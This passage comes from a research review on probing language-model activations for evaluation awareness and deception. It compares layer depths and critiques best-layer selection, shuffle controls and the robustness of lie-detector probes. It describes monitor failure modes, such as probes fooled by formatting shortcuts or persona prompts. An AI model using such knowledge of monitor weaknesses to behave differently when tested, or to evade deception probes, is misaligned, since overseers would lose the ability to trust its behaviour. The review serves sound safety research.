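Suppose the floor is 0.92, and probes on layers 2 and 20 alone score 0.93 and 0.91. Layer 2 scores higher in the ordinary profile. But if adding layer 2 to the word counts gives 0.93 and adding layer 20 gives 0.96, the shares are 0.125 and 0.5, so layer 20 adds far more information that the word counts lack.

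The prompts would have to change too. Garg calls for data in which the wording doesn't give away the user's attributes. The cues in such data should require some knowledge or reasoning to interpret. For example, a user who mentions a fortieth school reunion is probably in their late fifties, but a classifier trained only on users stating their age can't infer this from word counts. Some cues have to remain, because without them the model would have nothing to infer from and the ceiling would drop to the floor. Training on some kinds of cue and testing on others would lower the floor toward chance, as it did for the truth probes.

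Researchers could check whether a paired probe for test context has learned anything beyond the habits of ShareGPT users by leaving a whole source out of training and testing on it. The casual tests should keep their questions. Pairs of prompts with the same topic and layout, in which only an inconsistency between two details reveals that one scenario is staged, would also help. Each prompt needs two labels, its origin and the model's own judgement, and the probes should cover every layer from the embeddings onward, both at the last token and averaged across tokens.

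If probes mostly read wording, adding activations to word counts should barely improve accuracy at any layer. If the model infers its situation, accuracy should improve at some depth, and the first layer where it does would be a better estimate of where the inference happens than the layer where an ordinary probe is most accurate.

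## Whether situational facts appear before task content

The test-context studies measured the depth at which models represent their situation but not the depth at which they work out their task, so they cannot by themselves show that the situation comes first. Other studies of how models recall facts and solve problems, some using the same models, show where task content appears, but their results are hard to compare with the test-context peaks.

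### Recalling a fact

The standard account of recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should continue with "Apple". They used two older models, GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), and tested each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

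Geva and colleagues converted each layer's activation at the last token of the subject (here "Music") into a ranking of the model's vocabulary, then counted how many of the top 50 words were related to the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The early MLPs contributed most of these words, although earlier work had focused on MLPs in the middle layers. The researchers then stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to the subject, a few layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Recall therefore happens at two or more depths. The model gathers information about the subject in early layers, and attention extracts the answer from it in later layers, at the last token of the prompt.

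Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured more exactly where the gathering ends. They used 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. They froze the subject's activation after one layer by copying it into all the later ones, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. The average was layer 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen3, relative depths of 0.14 and 0.22, although some facts needed 15 or 20 layers. The freezing affects only the subject's tokens, so the last token of the prompt still passes through every layer and the answer may appear there much later.

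Even the gathering can happen at more than one depth. When Hochman and colleagues extended their search to later layers, they found a second set of layers that could produce the same answer in more than 80% of cases. On average, these alternatives ended at layer 13.93 in Llama and 18.06 in Qwen3. It isn't clear whether the models use them in ordinary runs.

Model families also differ in which components matter most for recalling facts. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models with 100 facts each, again at the last subject token. They added noise to the subject and then restored one component at a time. Early MLPs mattered most in GPT and Llama models, while early attention layers mattered most in Qwen models and the DeepSeek models based on them. The evidence for Qwen is mixed, because corrupting those attention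 layers had little effect until the researchers used a stronger intervention. Still, the important components were early in both groups, whereas test-context peaks are scattered through the network.

### Facts that depend on a date

The date in a question about who was president of South Korea in 2004 is task content, whereas the current year is a fact about the model's own situation. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for attention heads (units that work in parallel within an attention layer) that matter for dated facts but not for timeless ones. For each kind of fact, they removed the connections that contributed little to the right answer, then compared the connections that remained.

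Three 32-layer models have attention heads that help recall time-specific facts: at layers 15 and 18 in Llama-2-7B-chat, layer 17 in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and layer 10 in Phi-3-mini. Switching these heads off lowered the average probability of the correct time-specific answer from 29.7% to 25.6% in Llama, from 22.4% to 19.8% in Qwen and from 35.4% to 26.0% in Phi. The probability for timeless facts changed by less than one percentage point, so the heads are fairly specific to dates, but the models keep most of their ability to recall time-specific facts without them.

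Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, found earlier signs of dates in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. They used transcoders, which imitate a model's MLPs with many more units, few of them active at once, so that each unit is easier to interpret. At the tokens of the year, general units, which respond to any year, appeared in layers 4 to 7. Units for particular years appeared from layer 4 upward, and some of these also responded to events or topics, such as the coronavirus pandemic at layer 7 and the stock market at layer 14. Reversing 31 of the general units made the model less likely to name the year in its answer, while reversing 31 random units had little effect.

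The two studies probably find different depths partly because they use different methods. Govindan and colleagues looked at MLPs at the year token, while Park and colleagues singled out attention heads, which carry information between tokens. A model that represents the year first and moves it to other tokens later would fit the account by Geva and colleagues.

Even a date printed in the prompt can take many layers to become usable. In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) gave Qwen 2.5 models two dates in different formats, such as 20250314 and 14/03/2025, and probed the last token for whether the dates were the same. They used 1,000 pairs from each of three periods and recorded the first layer where the probe was at least 80% accurate. In the 28-layer, 7-billion-parameter model, this was layer 4 for dates between 1600 and 2010 but layer 17 for dates between 2010 and 2025.

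Bhatia and colleagues attribute the delay to the tokenizer unevenly splitting the "20" at the start of recent years. This is unlikely, because they also report that Qwen's tokenizer splits every date into single digits. Dates from 2025 to 2599 also reached 80% at layer 4. A simpler explanation is that recent dates are harder to tell apart. Two random dates from 1600 to 2010 nearly always differ in the century or the decade, while two from 2010 to 2025 always share the first two digits of the year. If so, the depth depends on how fine a distinction the probe has to make, and the same may be true of test context.

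### Solving a problem

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied when the 32-layer model Llama-3-8B combines the numbers in a sum, using sums of three numbers between 0 and 100. They ran the first layers normally and then replaced each token's activation with its average over many sums containing the same token at the same place. This removes anything the token has picked up about the other numbers. The model still answered correctly when they did this after 15 layers, but not after 16. The last token then needed access to the numbers in only two layers, 15 and 16 (counting from 0), after which it could finish the calculation by itself. With these restrictions, the model solved 99.5% of the sums it could normally solve. In an unrestricted run, the numbers may reach the last token earlier, but they don't need to.

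In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (November 2026) studied longer problems by having Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write out their reasoning on 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. They then used the activation at each reasoning token to replace the activation at the last token of a prompt that asked only for the answer, and recorded whether the model now answered correctly. A logistic regression probe predicted this outcome from the reasoning token's activation alone. Its average AUROC was 0.84 at layer 29 of 32 in Llama and 0.80 at layer 25 of 28 in Qwen. Control probes that could use only a token's position in the reasoning scored about 0.55 and 0.53.

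To save resources, Mehrafarin and Konstas stored only three late layers of each model and reported the middle one, which was layer 29 in Llama and layer 25 in Qwen. Neither layer is a peak. In Llama, layers 27, 29 and 31 scored 0.819, 0.836 and 0.838. In Qwen, layers 23, 25 and 27 scored within 0.002 of each other. The probes show that the information is available late in the network, but it could be just as easy to read much earlier.

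An earlier study, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026), covered more layers, copying activations at every other layer on 1,319 mathematics word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. In Llama, the copied activation led to the right answer most often at layer 17 (32.7% of attempts) and least often at layer 5 (18.2%). In Qwen, the highest rate was 35.3% at the last layer, 28, and the lowest was 24.4% at layer 7. Llama's middle and late layers did about equally well, at 31.4% and 30.0%, so its peak is not very informative either.

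It is also unclear how far these experiments locate a solution, because a copied activation could work simply by getting the model to write out its steps. Mehrafarin and colleagues found that activations copied from verbs and names in the reasoning worked better than those copied from numbers, which tended to produce short, wrong answers. In the November study, steering with a direction averaged over all the questions in a task raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on multi-step arithmetic, even though an averaged direction can't contain the answer to any one question. Directions built for individual questions reached 86% and 82%, and across all 25 tasks the averaged direction gave no improvement. So the activations contain information about the particular question, but on arithmetic some of the effect is more general.

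### Two models, many depths

Several of these studies used models for which there is also a test-context result. Here are their relative depths:

| Information | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Read from | What the depth means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test or real use (Nayan and colleagues; Manek) | 0.38 | 0.56 | average over the prompt | highest AUROC |
| Recalled fact (Hochman and colleagues) | 0.14 | not tested | subject's tokens | earliest layer at which the subject needs no more processing |
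| Whether two dates match (Bhatia and colleagues) | not tested | 0.14 or 0.61 | last token of the prompt | first layer with 80% accuracy |
| Solution, by copying (Mehrafarin and colleagues) | 0.53 | 1.00 | tokens of the reasoning | highest success rate |
| Solution, by probe (Mehrafarin and Konstas) | 0.91 | 0.89 | tokens of the reasoning | middle of three late layers |

The Llama column does not establish whether situational facts or task content appears first. The test-context peak comes after the recall of a fact, which suggests that task content comes first, but before the solution to a problem, which suggests that situational facts do.

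The biggest problem is that a lower layer means an earlier stage of processing only when the comparison is made at the same token. The solution studies used tokens that the model wrote after reading the prompt, so even a distinction found at layer 31 in the prompt would come before a solution found at layer 5 in the reasoning.

The depths also differ in whether they mark the first layer where a probe reaches a threshold, such as 80% accuracy, or the layer where it is most accurate. A probe that reaches the threshold does so at or before its most accurate layer, so comparing one fact's threshold layer with another fact's best layer makes the first fact look earlier.

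Sample size also limits how precisely layers can be compared. Manek's AUROC of 0.690 for Qwen 2.5 7B comes from 400 prompts and has a standard error of about 0.026, so layers with nearly equal scores are hard to rank. The November study had about two million activations per layer for each model, but they came from only 9,120 questions, and activations from the same piece of reasoning are strongly correlated.

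Finally, the two tasks have different baselines. Prompt length alone separates tests from real use slightly better than chance, but a recalled fact has to be one exact word from a large vocabulary, and no comparably simple cue would produce it.

### A date and a sum in one prompt

The earlier example prompt gives the date as 3 March 2026 and asks for 48 + 27. If Llama-3-8B handles this prompt as it handled the sums in the study by Mamidanna and colleagues, the apparent order depends on what the researcher compares:

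| Comparison | Likely result | Apparent order |
|---|---|---|
| The date at its own tokens, 75 at the last token | the date at about depth 0, the sum after the midpoint | situation first |
| The date and 48, each at its own tokens | both at about depth 0 | no difference |
| The date and 48, both at the last token | 48 by about the midpoint, the date possibly never | task first |

The first row compares a stated fact with an answer that the model has to compute, so the date would appear first even if it came from the question and the sum were about the model itself. The last row has a different bias, because the model has to use 48 to answer but not the date, so attention is unlikely to carry the date to the last token. If the user asked what day it was, the order could easily reverse.

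### A matched experiment

Neither these studies nor the test-context studies trained probes for both kinds of information on the same prompts. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) came closest in *The Other Mind*. They asked models how similar two years were and probed the last token at each layer. The probe targets included the distance between the years as plain numbers and their distance as seen from 2025. In Qwen 2.5 models, the plain distance became readable in early layers and the 2025-based distance in middle layers. If 2025 stands for the model's present, the task content appeared first. But the researchers chose 2025 themselves, and their estimates of the models' own reference years ranged from 2010 to 2024.

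A fair test would need four targets:

| | Situation | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | the day of the month | a number in the question |
| Inferred | whether the scenario is staged | whether a sum is even |

For the stated pair, the day and the number should come from the same range, such as 10 to 28, so that both use the same tokens. Swapping their order in half of the prompts would ensure that neither is always closer to the end. Within each order, half of the questions should require the day and half the number, to separate the kind of fact from its relevance to the question.

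For the inferred pair, no single word should reveal the label. Whether a sum is even, for example, depends on both numbers. Similarly, the only clue that a scenario is staged could be a mismatch between two details, such as the order numbers in a customer's message and on the attached receipt.

All four probes should read the last token, after identical formatting, at every layer from the embeddings onward. Each target $t$ needs its own floor $f_t$, from a classifier that sees only word counts. With $s_t(\ell)$ for the probe's score at layer $\ell$, $m_t$ for its best score and $L$ for the number of layers, a reasonable measure of depth is the point at which the probe has covered half of the distance from its floor to its best score:

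$$d_t = \frac{1}{L}\,\min\Big\{\ell : s_t(\ell) \ge f_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(m_t - f_t)\Big\}.$$

If the floor is 0.5 and the best score is 0.9, the probe has to reach the midpoint, 0.7. If it first does so at layer 12 of 32, the depth is 0.375. For a target with a floor of 0.6 and a best score of 0.7, the probe would only have to reach 0.65, so a weak signal isn't automatically counted as appearing late.

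Within each row of the table, the difference $d_{\text{situation}} - d_{\text{task}}$ shows which appears first. Researchers could estimate an interval for this difference by repeatedly resampling the prompts with replacement, keeping training and test prompts apart, then retraining the probes and recomputing both depths each time. A difference of −0.10 with a 95% interval from −0.19 to −0.02 would mean that the situational fact appears first. With an interval from −0.30 to 0.12, the order would remain unknown.

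If models represent their situation first, the difference should be negative in both rows, whichever fact the question requires. If the order changes with the question, the layer at which each fact appears mostly reflects what attention has to retrieve for the answer. If the situation comes first only when the date is stated and the sum has to be computed, it appears earlier because the model needs extra layers to do the arithmetic.

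## How choosing the layer with the best validation score misleads

Nearly every published depth for evaluation awareness is the layer where a probe scored highest on validation prompts, which are labelled prompts kept out of the probe's training. Researchers often report that score as the result. This can go wrong in three ways: the score is too high, the layer may have scored highest by chance, and the probe at that layer may track something other than the fact being studied. More prompts reduce the first two errors but not the third.

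### The best of many useless layers

Suppose a probe's scores have nothing to do with the labels. Its AUROC is then 0.5 on average, but on any particular set of prompts it lands somewhat above or below. With $m$ test prompts and $n$ real-use prompts, every ordering of the scores is equally likely, and the standard error of the AUROC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}.$$

With one prompt of each kind, the AUROC is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its standard error is 0.5, which matches the formula. With 200 of each kind, as in the stages_oversight prompts, the standard error is 0.029.

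A single useless layer exceeds 0.56 on those prompts only about 2% of the time. The best of many layers does so routinely. If the layers' errors are independent, the highest AUROC among useless layers averages:

| Prompts per class | Standard error | Best of 16 layers | Best of 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.092 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.029 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

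A small pilot study with 20 prompts per class could thus report an AUROC of 0.72 from an 80-layer model that carries no signal. The table also shows why comparisons between model sizes can mislead. Larger models usually have more layers, and so more chances that one will score well by chance. A plot of best scores against size, like the one Chaudhary and colleagues used for their power law, would therefore slope slightly upward even if every probe were useless.

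Independence is the worst case. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so their scores rise and fall together. If 80 layers behaved like eight independent ones, the best useless layer would average 0.54 on the stages_oversight prompts, not 0.57. Nobody can read the effective number of layers off the architecture, so the chance level has to come from the data:

1. Shuffle the labels among the prompts, keeping each prompt's scores at all layers together.
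2. Compute the AUROC at every layer and keep only the highest.
3. Repeat this 999 times.
4. Count how many of the 999 maxima reach the real one. If none does, the p-value is 1/1,000.

Keeping each prompt's scores together preserves the correlation between layers. If the researchers trained the probe on the same labels, they have to retrain it at every layer after each shuffle. If the prompts come in matched pairs, they should swap labels only within each pair.

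Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to detect whether the answer to a medical exam question is correct. Their main results are AUROCs from the best layers, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.77. As a check, they also trained probes on shuffled labels, but for these they cite the average AUROC over all layers, 0.488. The best layers of the shuffled-label probes averaged 0.557 and reached 0.622 in one of 16 combinations of model and writing style. The signal is real, since the main results are still higher, but 0.557 is a fairer comparison than 0.488 because it also comes from choosing the best layer.

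A random-direction control tests whether the trained direction beats an arbitrary one, so it doesn't replace the shuffling. An arbitrary direction can do well if the two classes differ in some way that affects much of the activation. Mallen and colleagues drew ten million random directions for their quirky models, reversed those that pointed the wrong way on the training data, and found that directions tracking the true answer reasonably well were fairly common. The random control therefore needs the same selection as the probe, with one direction drawn per layer and only the best score kept.

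### What selection adds in practice

The most direct measurement of the inflation comes from models of brain recordings. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed six models trained on EEG, the electrical activity measured at the scalp. For each model and an untrained copy of it, they trained a probe at every internal stage on three datasets, which makes 36 combinations. They compared two ways of choosing the stage. One takes the stage $\hat{s}$ with the best validation score and scores it once on test data. The other takes the best test score directly. With $M_s$ for the score at stage $s$, the difference is

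$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}}, \qquad \hat{s} = \arg\max_s M_s^{\text{val}}.$$

On average $\pi$ was 0.034, and the largest value was 0.191. The average hides a large difference between the datasets:

| Dataset | What the probe has to tell apart | Test recordings | Average $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA | people with and without Alzheimer's disease | 159 | 0.075 |
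| BCI IV 2a | four imagined movements | 1,152 | 0.016 |
| Lee2019 | two imagined movements | 2,600 | 0.011 |

The smallest test set has by far the largest inflation, and its 159 recordings come from only four people, so the effective sample is even smaller. However, only part of $\pi$ is inflation. It cannot be negative, and it also grows when the stage chosen on validation data is a poor one, for example because the people in the validation data differ from those in the test data.

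The data used to select a stage also changed conclusions about depth. In nine of the 36 combinations, the intermediate stage that Jeon and colleagues chose on test data seemed to beat the model's output stage, but the one they chose on validation data fell short of it by more than 0.01. In one model, an apparent advantage of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139.

An intermediate peak survived validation in 11 combinations. The largest advantage among them, 0.202, came from a model the researchers had built themselves, but an untrained copy of that model has nearly the same peak, with an advantage of 0.183. So a peak can be repeatable and still reflect the architecture rather than anything the model learned. Depth studies of language models could also test an untrained model, as van Adrichem and colleagues did when they tried their year swap on a model with random weights.

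### Nearly tied layers

Even if the highest validation score is not inflated, it is much less certain which layer is best than how well the best layer performs. Suppose one layer is truly better than another by 0.01, and the measured difference has a standard error of 0.02. The true difference is then half a standard error, so the worse layer scores higher 31% of the time.

These numbers are realistic. If each layer's AUROC has a standard error $s$ and the errors of the two layers have a correlation $\rho$, the difference has a standard error of

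$$s_d = s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

For an AUROC around 0.69 on 400 prompts, $s$ is about 0.026, so a correlation of 0.7 between two layers' scores gives a standard error of about 0.02 for their difference. With 1,600 prompts, the worse layer would still score higher 16% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take about 4,300 prompts, more than ten times as many as stages_oversight has.

Choosing the wrong one of two nearly tied layers hardly matters if they are neighbours, but it does when the profile is flat or has two humps, because the tied layers can then be far apart. A near-tie would explain why Qwen3-14B's peak moved far across the network when Nayan and colleagues switched on its reasoning mode. Jeon and colleagues ran one of their models twice, and nearly tied validation scores led them to select a different stage each time. The trained model beat its untrained copy by 0.011 in one run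 and by 0.104 in the other.

Mishra and colleagues describe their choice of layer as stable because a median of eight layers had confidence intervals that overlap with the best layer's. That is a good reason to trust the score, which would be similar at any of the eight. For a claim about depth it is bad news. They probed every second layer of models with about 30 layers, so around half of the network is still in the running. (Overlapping intervals are a generous criterion, since all layers are scored on the same prompts and a paired comparison would rule some of them out.)

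Very easy validation data produce another kind of tie, in which many layers score almost perfectly. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They chose the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC: layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and 20 for high-stakes situations. They conclude that the best layer moves later as the behaviour gets more complex. But the deception probe scored at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so a difference of at most 0.004 in AUROC put its best layer at 12 rather than at 20, the best layer for high-stakes situations. Deception may still become readable earlier than the other two behaviours, but showing that would require comparing the layers where each behaviour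 first becomes readable.

Luck in where the peak falls also affects averages over many models. If every profile were flat, the peaks would be spread evenly across the network, with a median relative depth of about 0.5. Nayan and colleagues' median of 0.46 is close to that, and only slightly more of their peaks fall in the first and last fifths of the network than an even spread would put there. The survey as a whole is therefore compatible with peaks that fall at random. However, eight of the 12 instruction-tuned models peak between 0.34 and 0.44, where an even spread would put only about one. Luck alone would hardly produce such a cluster, even though the models are related and the range was picked after seeing the results.

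### How the awareness studies hold up

Nguyen and colleagues chose the best layer for each training set using the stages_oversight prompts and reported its score on the same prompts, so their scores are somewhat too high. The bias is small compared with the signal. They trained 480 probes, and the best of 480 independent useless probes would score only 0.59 on average on these prompts, far below 0.816. Their weakest selected probe scored 0.642, which is also above 0.59.

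Picking the best layer can also slightly inflate the score when the signal is real. A score of 0.816 has a standard error of about 0.021. If ten layers were truly tied, with errors correlated at 0.7, picking the best of them would add about 0.02. So 0.80 is a reasonable guess at the corrected score, and the 0.013 difference between the two best training sets is too small to rank them.

Their random control is weaker than it looks because they tested random directions only at the layer they had already chosen. The trained probe had 80 chances, so the random directions should have had 80 too, and the best of those would probably have scored higher than the 0.517 they reported. Still, the trained probe scored about 0.3 above that, and selection can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

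They also tuned the cut-off on these prompts to maximise sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which reached 0.55. Tuning the cut-off for a useless score on 400 prompts would yield about 0.06 on average, so tuning inflated this result only slightly. They then used the same cut-off for the safety tests, so tuning could not have inflated those results.

The best layer is less certain than its score. Nguyen and colleagues' four training sets led to layers 23 and 24, but these are not four independent confirmations, because all four layers were chosen on the same 400 prompts. If those prompts happen to raise the score at layer 23, they may do so for every probe. The same applies to the two Llama peaks on which Manek agrees with Nayan and colleagues.

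Ten of the 11 peaks in Manek's results have an AUROC of at least 0.660, more than five standard errors above chance. The exception, Gemma-2-27B, peaks at 0.586. If its 46 layers were all useless and independent, the best would average 0.564 and would reach 0.586 in about one sweep in 15. Real layers are correlated, which makes such a result rarer, so the model may well carry a weak signal. But with a peak this low and a standard error of almost 0.03 per layer, the maximum could have come from a large part of the network, so the reported depth of 0.304 is very weak evidence of where the signal is strongest.

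### A high score for the wrong thing

Large samples and careful statistics don't help if the validation prompts share a shortcut with the training prompts. The probe can score perfectly on both by using the shortcut, and the layer with the best validation score is the one where the shortcut is easiest to read.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues ran into this problem in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), which compared ten probes for truth, lying or deception in Llama 3.3 70B. For each probe, they chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out training data. This gave a layer between 18 and 34 (of 80) for eight probes, but layers 4 and 5 for the other two, both designed at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

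The two probes have unusual training data. The "instruction probe" is trained on true scientific statements, each shown once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe only has to detect which instruction came first, and attention can carry that information within a few layers, which probably explains why layer 4 had the best validation score. The "question probe" is trained on a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", answered once with yes and once with no, so validation has very little data for comparing layers.

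Von Klinski and colleagues considered these layers too early and chose again, this time on a set of role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie. That gave layers 22 and 36. They then tested all four versions on five sets of true and false answers. In the first two, the model plays a persona who denies basic facts, such as a flat-earther. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones:

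| Test | Instruction probe, layer 4 | Instruction probe, layer 22 | Question probe, layer 5 | Question probe, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer from the normal assistant, false one from the persona | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Both answers placed under the persona's system message | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| Earlier turns make the false answer more likely | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
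| The character privately believes the false answer | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| The true answer breaks a formatting rule that the false one follows | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

The early layers picked by validation are clearly poor, with most scores close to 0.5, but the later layers picked by the role-plays don't pass either. The instruction probe does better at layer 22 than at layer 4 on two tests and worse on three, and its average over the five is slightly lower (0.523 against 0.536). At layer 22 it scores 0.170 on the formatting test, which means that it usually ranks the obedient false answer above the disobedient true one, so a monitor with that error would do worse than guessing.

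At layer 36, the question probe's score ranges from 0.000 to 0.956 across tests. Reversing the probe's sign would turn the 0.000 into a perfect score, but it would also turn the 0.956 into 0.044. The later layers have a much stronger signal, but it correlates positively with the truth in some tests and negatively in others.

Two probes that read the same layer can score very differently. Von Klinski and colleagues built a new probe whose training data include questions with an order to give the wrong answer, so that obedience and truth conflict. An older design learns from similar statements of fact without those questions. On the formatting test, the new probe scores 1.000 and the older one 0.105. When both of a persona's answers appear under the same system message, the new probe scores 0.976 and the older one 0.885. Both probes use layer 20, so the layer can't explain any of the difference.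 The perfect formatting score is expected, because the researchers designed the new probe's training data to remove the formatting shortcut.

The shortcut can also be in a late layer. In the experiment in *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, the late probe had fitted particular phrases. Always distrusting early layers would therefore be as bad a rule as always distrusting late ones.

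Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes show that a probe with a perfect validation score can still do much worse on new data. In their training pairs, the assistant's words are identical and only the system message makes them honest or deceptive. Four of their five probes scored above 0.95 on one new dataset built the same way, but the best probe reached only 0.706 on role-plays where the answers themselves differ. They fitted the probes only at layer 12, so a different layer might have done better. Model size may also explain the low score, since a similar probe at layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B had scored 0.964 on the same role-plays.

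### How the rule changes a measured shift

The medical study shows how much the choice of rule can matter when prompts change. Mishra and colleagues trained their probes on questions in textbook prose and tested them on the same facts rewritten as a patient's question, a clinical note or a casual message. They report the average drop in AUROC under three rules:

| How the layer is chosen | Average drop |
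|---|---|
| Separately for each model and style, on the test prompts | 0.095 |
| One layer per model, with the best average over all four styles | 0.080 |
| One layer per model, with the best score on textbook prose | 0.160 |

The first rule gives the headline figure, but using it requires labelled answers in the new style. The third rule matches the case where a probe is used on a style its designers never saw, and under that rule the drop is two thirds larger. In Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, the drop grows from 0.064 to 0.177.

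The rule for choosing the layer also affects the order of the effects in the study's main comparison. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a change of style does less damage than a change of exam. Moving from their training exam to a second one, MedMCQA, produced a drop of 0.21, "roughly twice" the drop for style. But they measured the effect of a new exam at the layer that was best on textbook prose, so the comparable drop for style is 0.160, not 0.095. That is still smaller than the drop for MedMCQA, but larger than the drop of 0.12 for a third set of exam questions, the medical part of MMLU.

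Researchers who study evaluation awareness also have to choose a layer when they test a probe from one benchmark on another. If they pick the best-scoring layer separately for each benchmark, the probe will seem to transfer better than it would in use.

### Better rules

Several alternatives are available, and they fix different errors:

| Rule | Inflated score | Unstable location | Wrong target |
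|---|---|---|---|
| Nested cross-validation | removes it | makes it visible | no help |
| Earliest informative layer | no help without new test prompts | helps a little | helps only if the shortcut sits late |
| Selection on shifted data | removes it if a third dataset gives the score | no help | helps with similar shifts |
| Layer fixed beforehand | removes it | avoids the question | no help |
| Whole profile with an interval on the peak | makes it visible | makes it visible | no help |

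**Nested cross-validation** chooses the layer without using the data that the probe is scored on. Researchers split the prompts into, say, five groups and set one aside. They compare the layers by ordinary cross-validation on the other four groups, choose a layer, and train a probe there on the same four groups. They score that probe on the group they set aside, repeat the procedure for each group, and average the scores. If the direction comes from other data, like the yes-and-no pairs of Nguyen and colleagues, the inner step only has to choose a layer and takes almost no compute.

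Related prompts have to stay in the same group. Mehrafarin and Konstas split their data by question, and Bajwa and Poesio kept both members of a pair together. The five rounds may well choose five different layers. The average score then describes the procedure rather than any one layer, but the spread of the choices is still useful, because choices of 22, 23, 23, 24 and 25 would support a claim about depth and choices of 4, 23, 23, 51 and 70 would not.

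**The earliest informative layer** is a rule from Mallen and colleagues. It first collects every layer that comes close to the best one on validation data of the same kind as the training data,

$$\mathcal{I} = \{\ell : \text{AUROC}(\ell) - 0.5 \ge 0.95\,(\text{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5)\},$$

and then takes the earliest layer in $\mathcal{I}$. If the best AUROC is 0.90, any layer with at least 0.88 qualifies. If $\mathcal{I}$ is empty, which happens only when every layer scores below 0.5, the rule falls back on the middle layer.

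The preference for early layers comes from the training prompts of Mallen and colleagues, in which the true answer was also the answer the model was about to give, so a probe could learn either one. They found that probes in the middle layers usually kept following the truth when the two differed, while probes in later layers were less predictable. The shortcut of tracking the model's upcoming answer was therefore a problem of later layers. For test context, the most obvious shortcut is vocabulary, which is represented in early layers, so a rule that prefers early layers would favour it. On the instruction probe in Llama 3.3 70B, that rule would have chosen layer 4 or an earlier one.

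The tolerance is also narrowest when the signal is weak, which is when the data can least distinguish between layers. With a best score of 0.816, a layer has to reach 0.800 to qualify, a margin of 0.016. With a best score of 0.586, it has to reach 0.582, a margin of 0.004, even though the standard error is 0.029. A margin of one standard error of the difference between a layer's score and the best score would make more sense.

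**Selection on shifted data** means choosing the layer on prompts that differ from the training prompts in the way real ones are likely to. In the medical study, using all four styles to choose the layer halved the drop from 0.160 to 0.080, although part of that gain is inflated because the same prompts were used to choose the layer and to score it. Avoiding this requires separate datasets for training, choosing the layer and measuring the result. A layer that does well on one shift can still fail badly on another, as the role-plays that led to layers 22 and 36 show, so it is safer to use several shifts and choose the layer whose worst score is highest. For test context, one of these shifts could be Devbunova's real requests rewritten as benchmark questions.

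Fixing the layer beforehand removes the search for the best one. Mehrafarin and Konstas reported the middle one of their three late layers, which scored only 0.002 below the best of the three in Llama 3.1 8B. Testing one fixed layer can't show where the information peaks, but it is the right way to test a depth that somebody else has already proposed. For example, anyone with new test prompts and real-use prompts could score the published direction at layer 23 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and compare the result with scores from a few other layers named in advance.

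**Whole profiles** are what a claim about depth needs most. Jeon and colleagues recommend publishing the full curve along with the selected layer. An interval on the peak should go with it:

1. Draw as many prompts as the study used, with replacement, separately for each class.
2. Compute the AUROC at every layer and note which layer is best.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains 95% of the best layers.

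If the best layer ranges from 20 to 27 of 80 across resamples, the peak lies at a relative depth of 0.25 to 0.34 and can meaningfully be compared with another model's. If it ranges from 3 to 71, the study has detected a signal without locating its depth. When the best layers fall into two separate clusters, the report should give both, since a single range would include layers in between that never came first. Resampling only approximates the uncertainty in the position of a maximum, especially when layers nearly tie, so the ends of the range are rough.

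Shuffling and resampling would take little computation for the existing studies. The probes of Nguyen and colleagues give one score per prompt and layer, so a single training set gives 400 × 80 = 32,000 scores on the stages_oversight prompts. Once these are stored, both procedures take minutes on a laptop and need no further runs of the model.

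## Whether the layer that shows a fact is the layer that uses it

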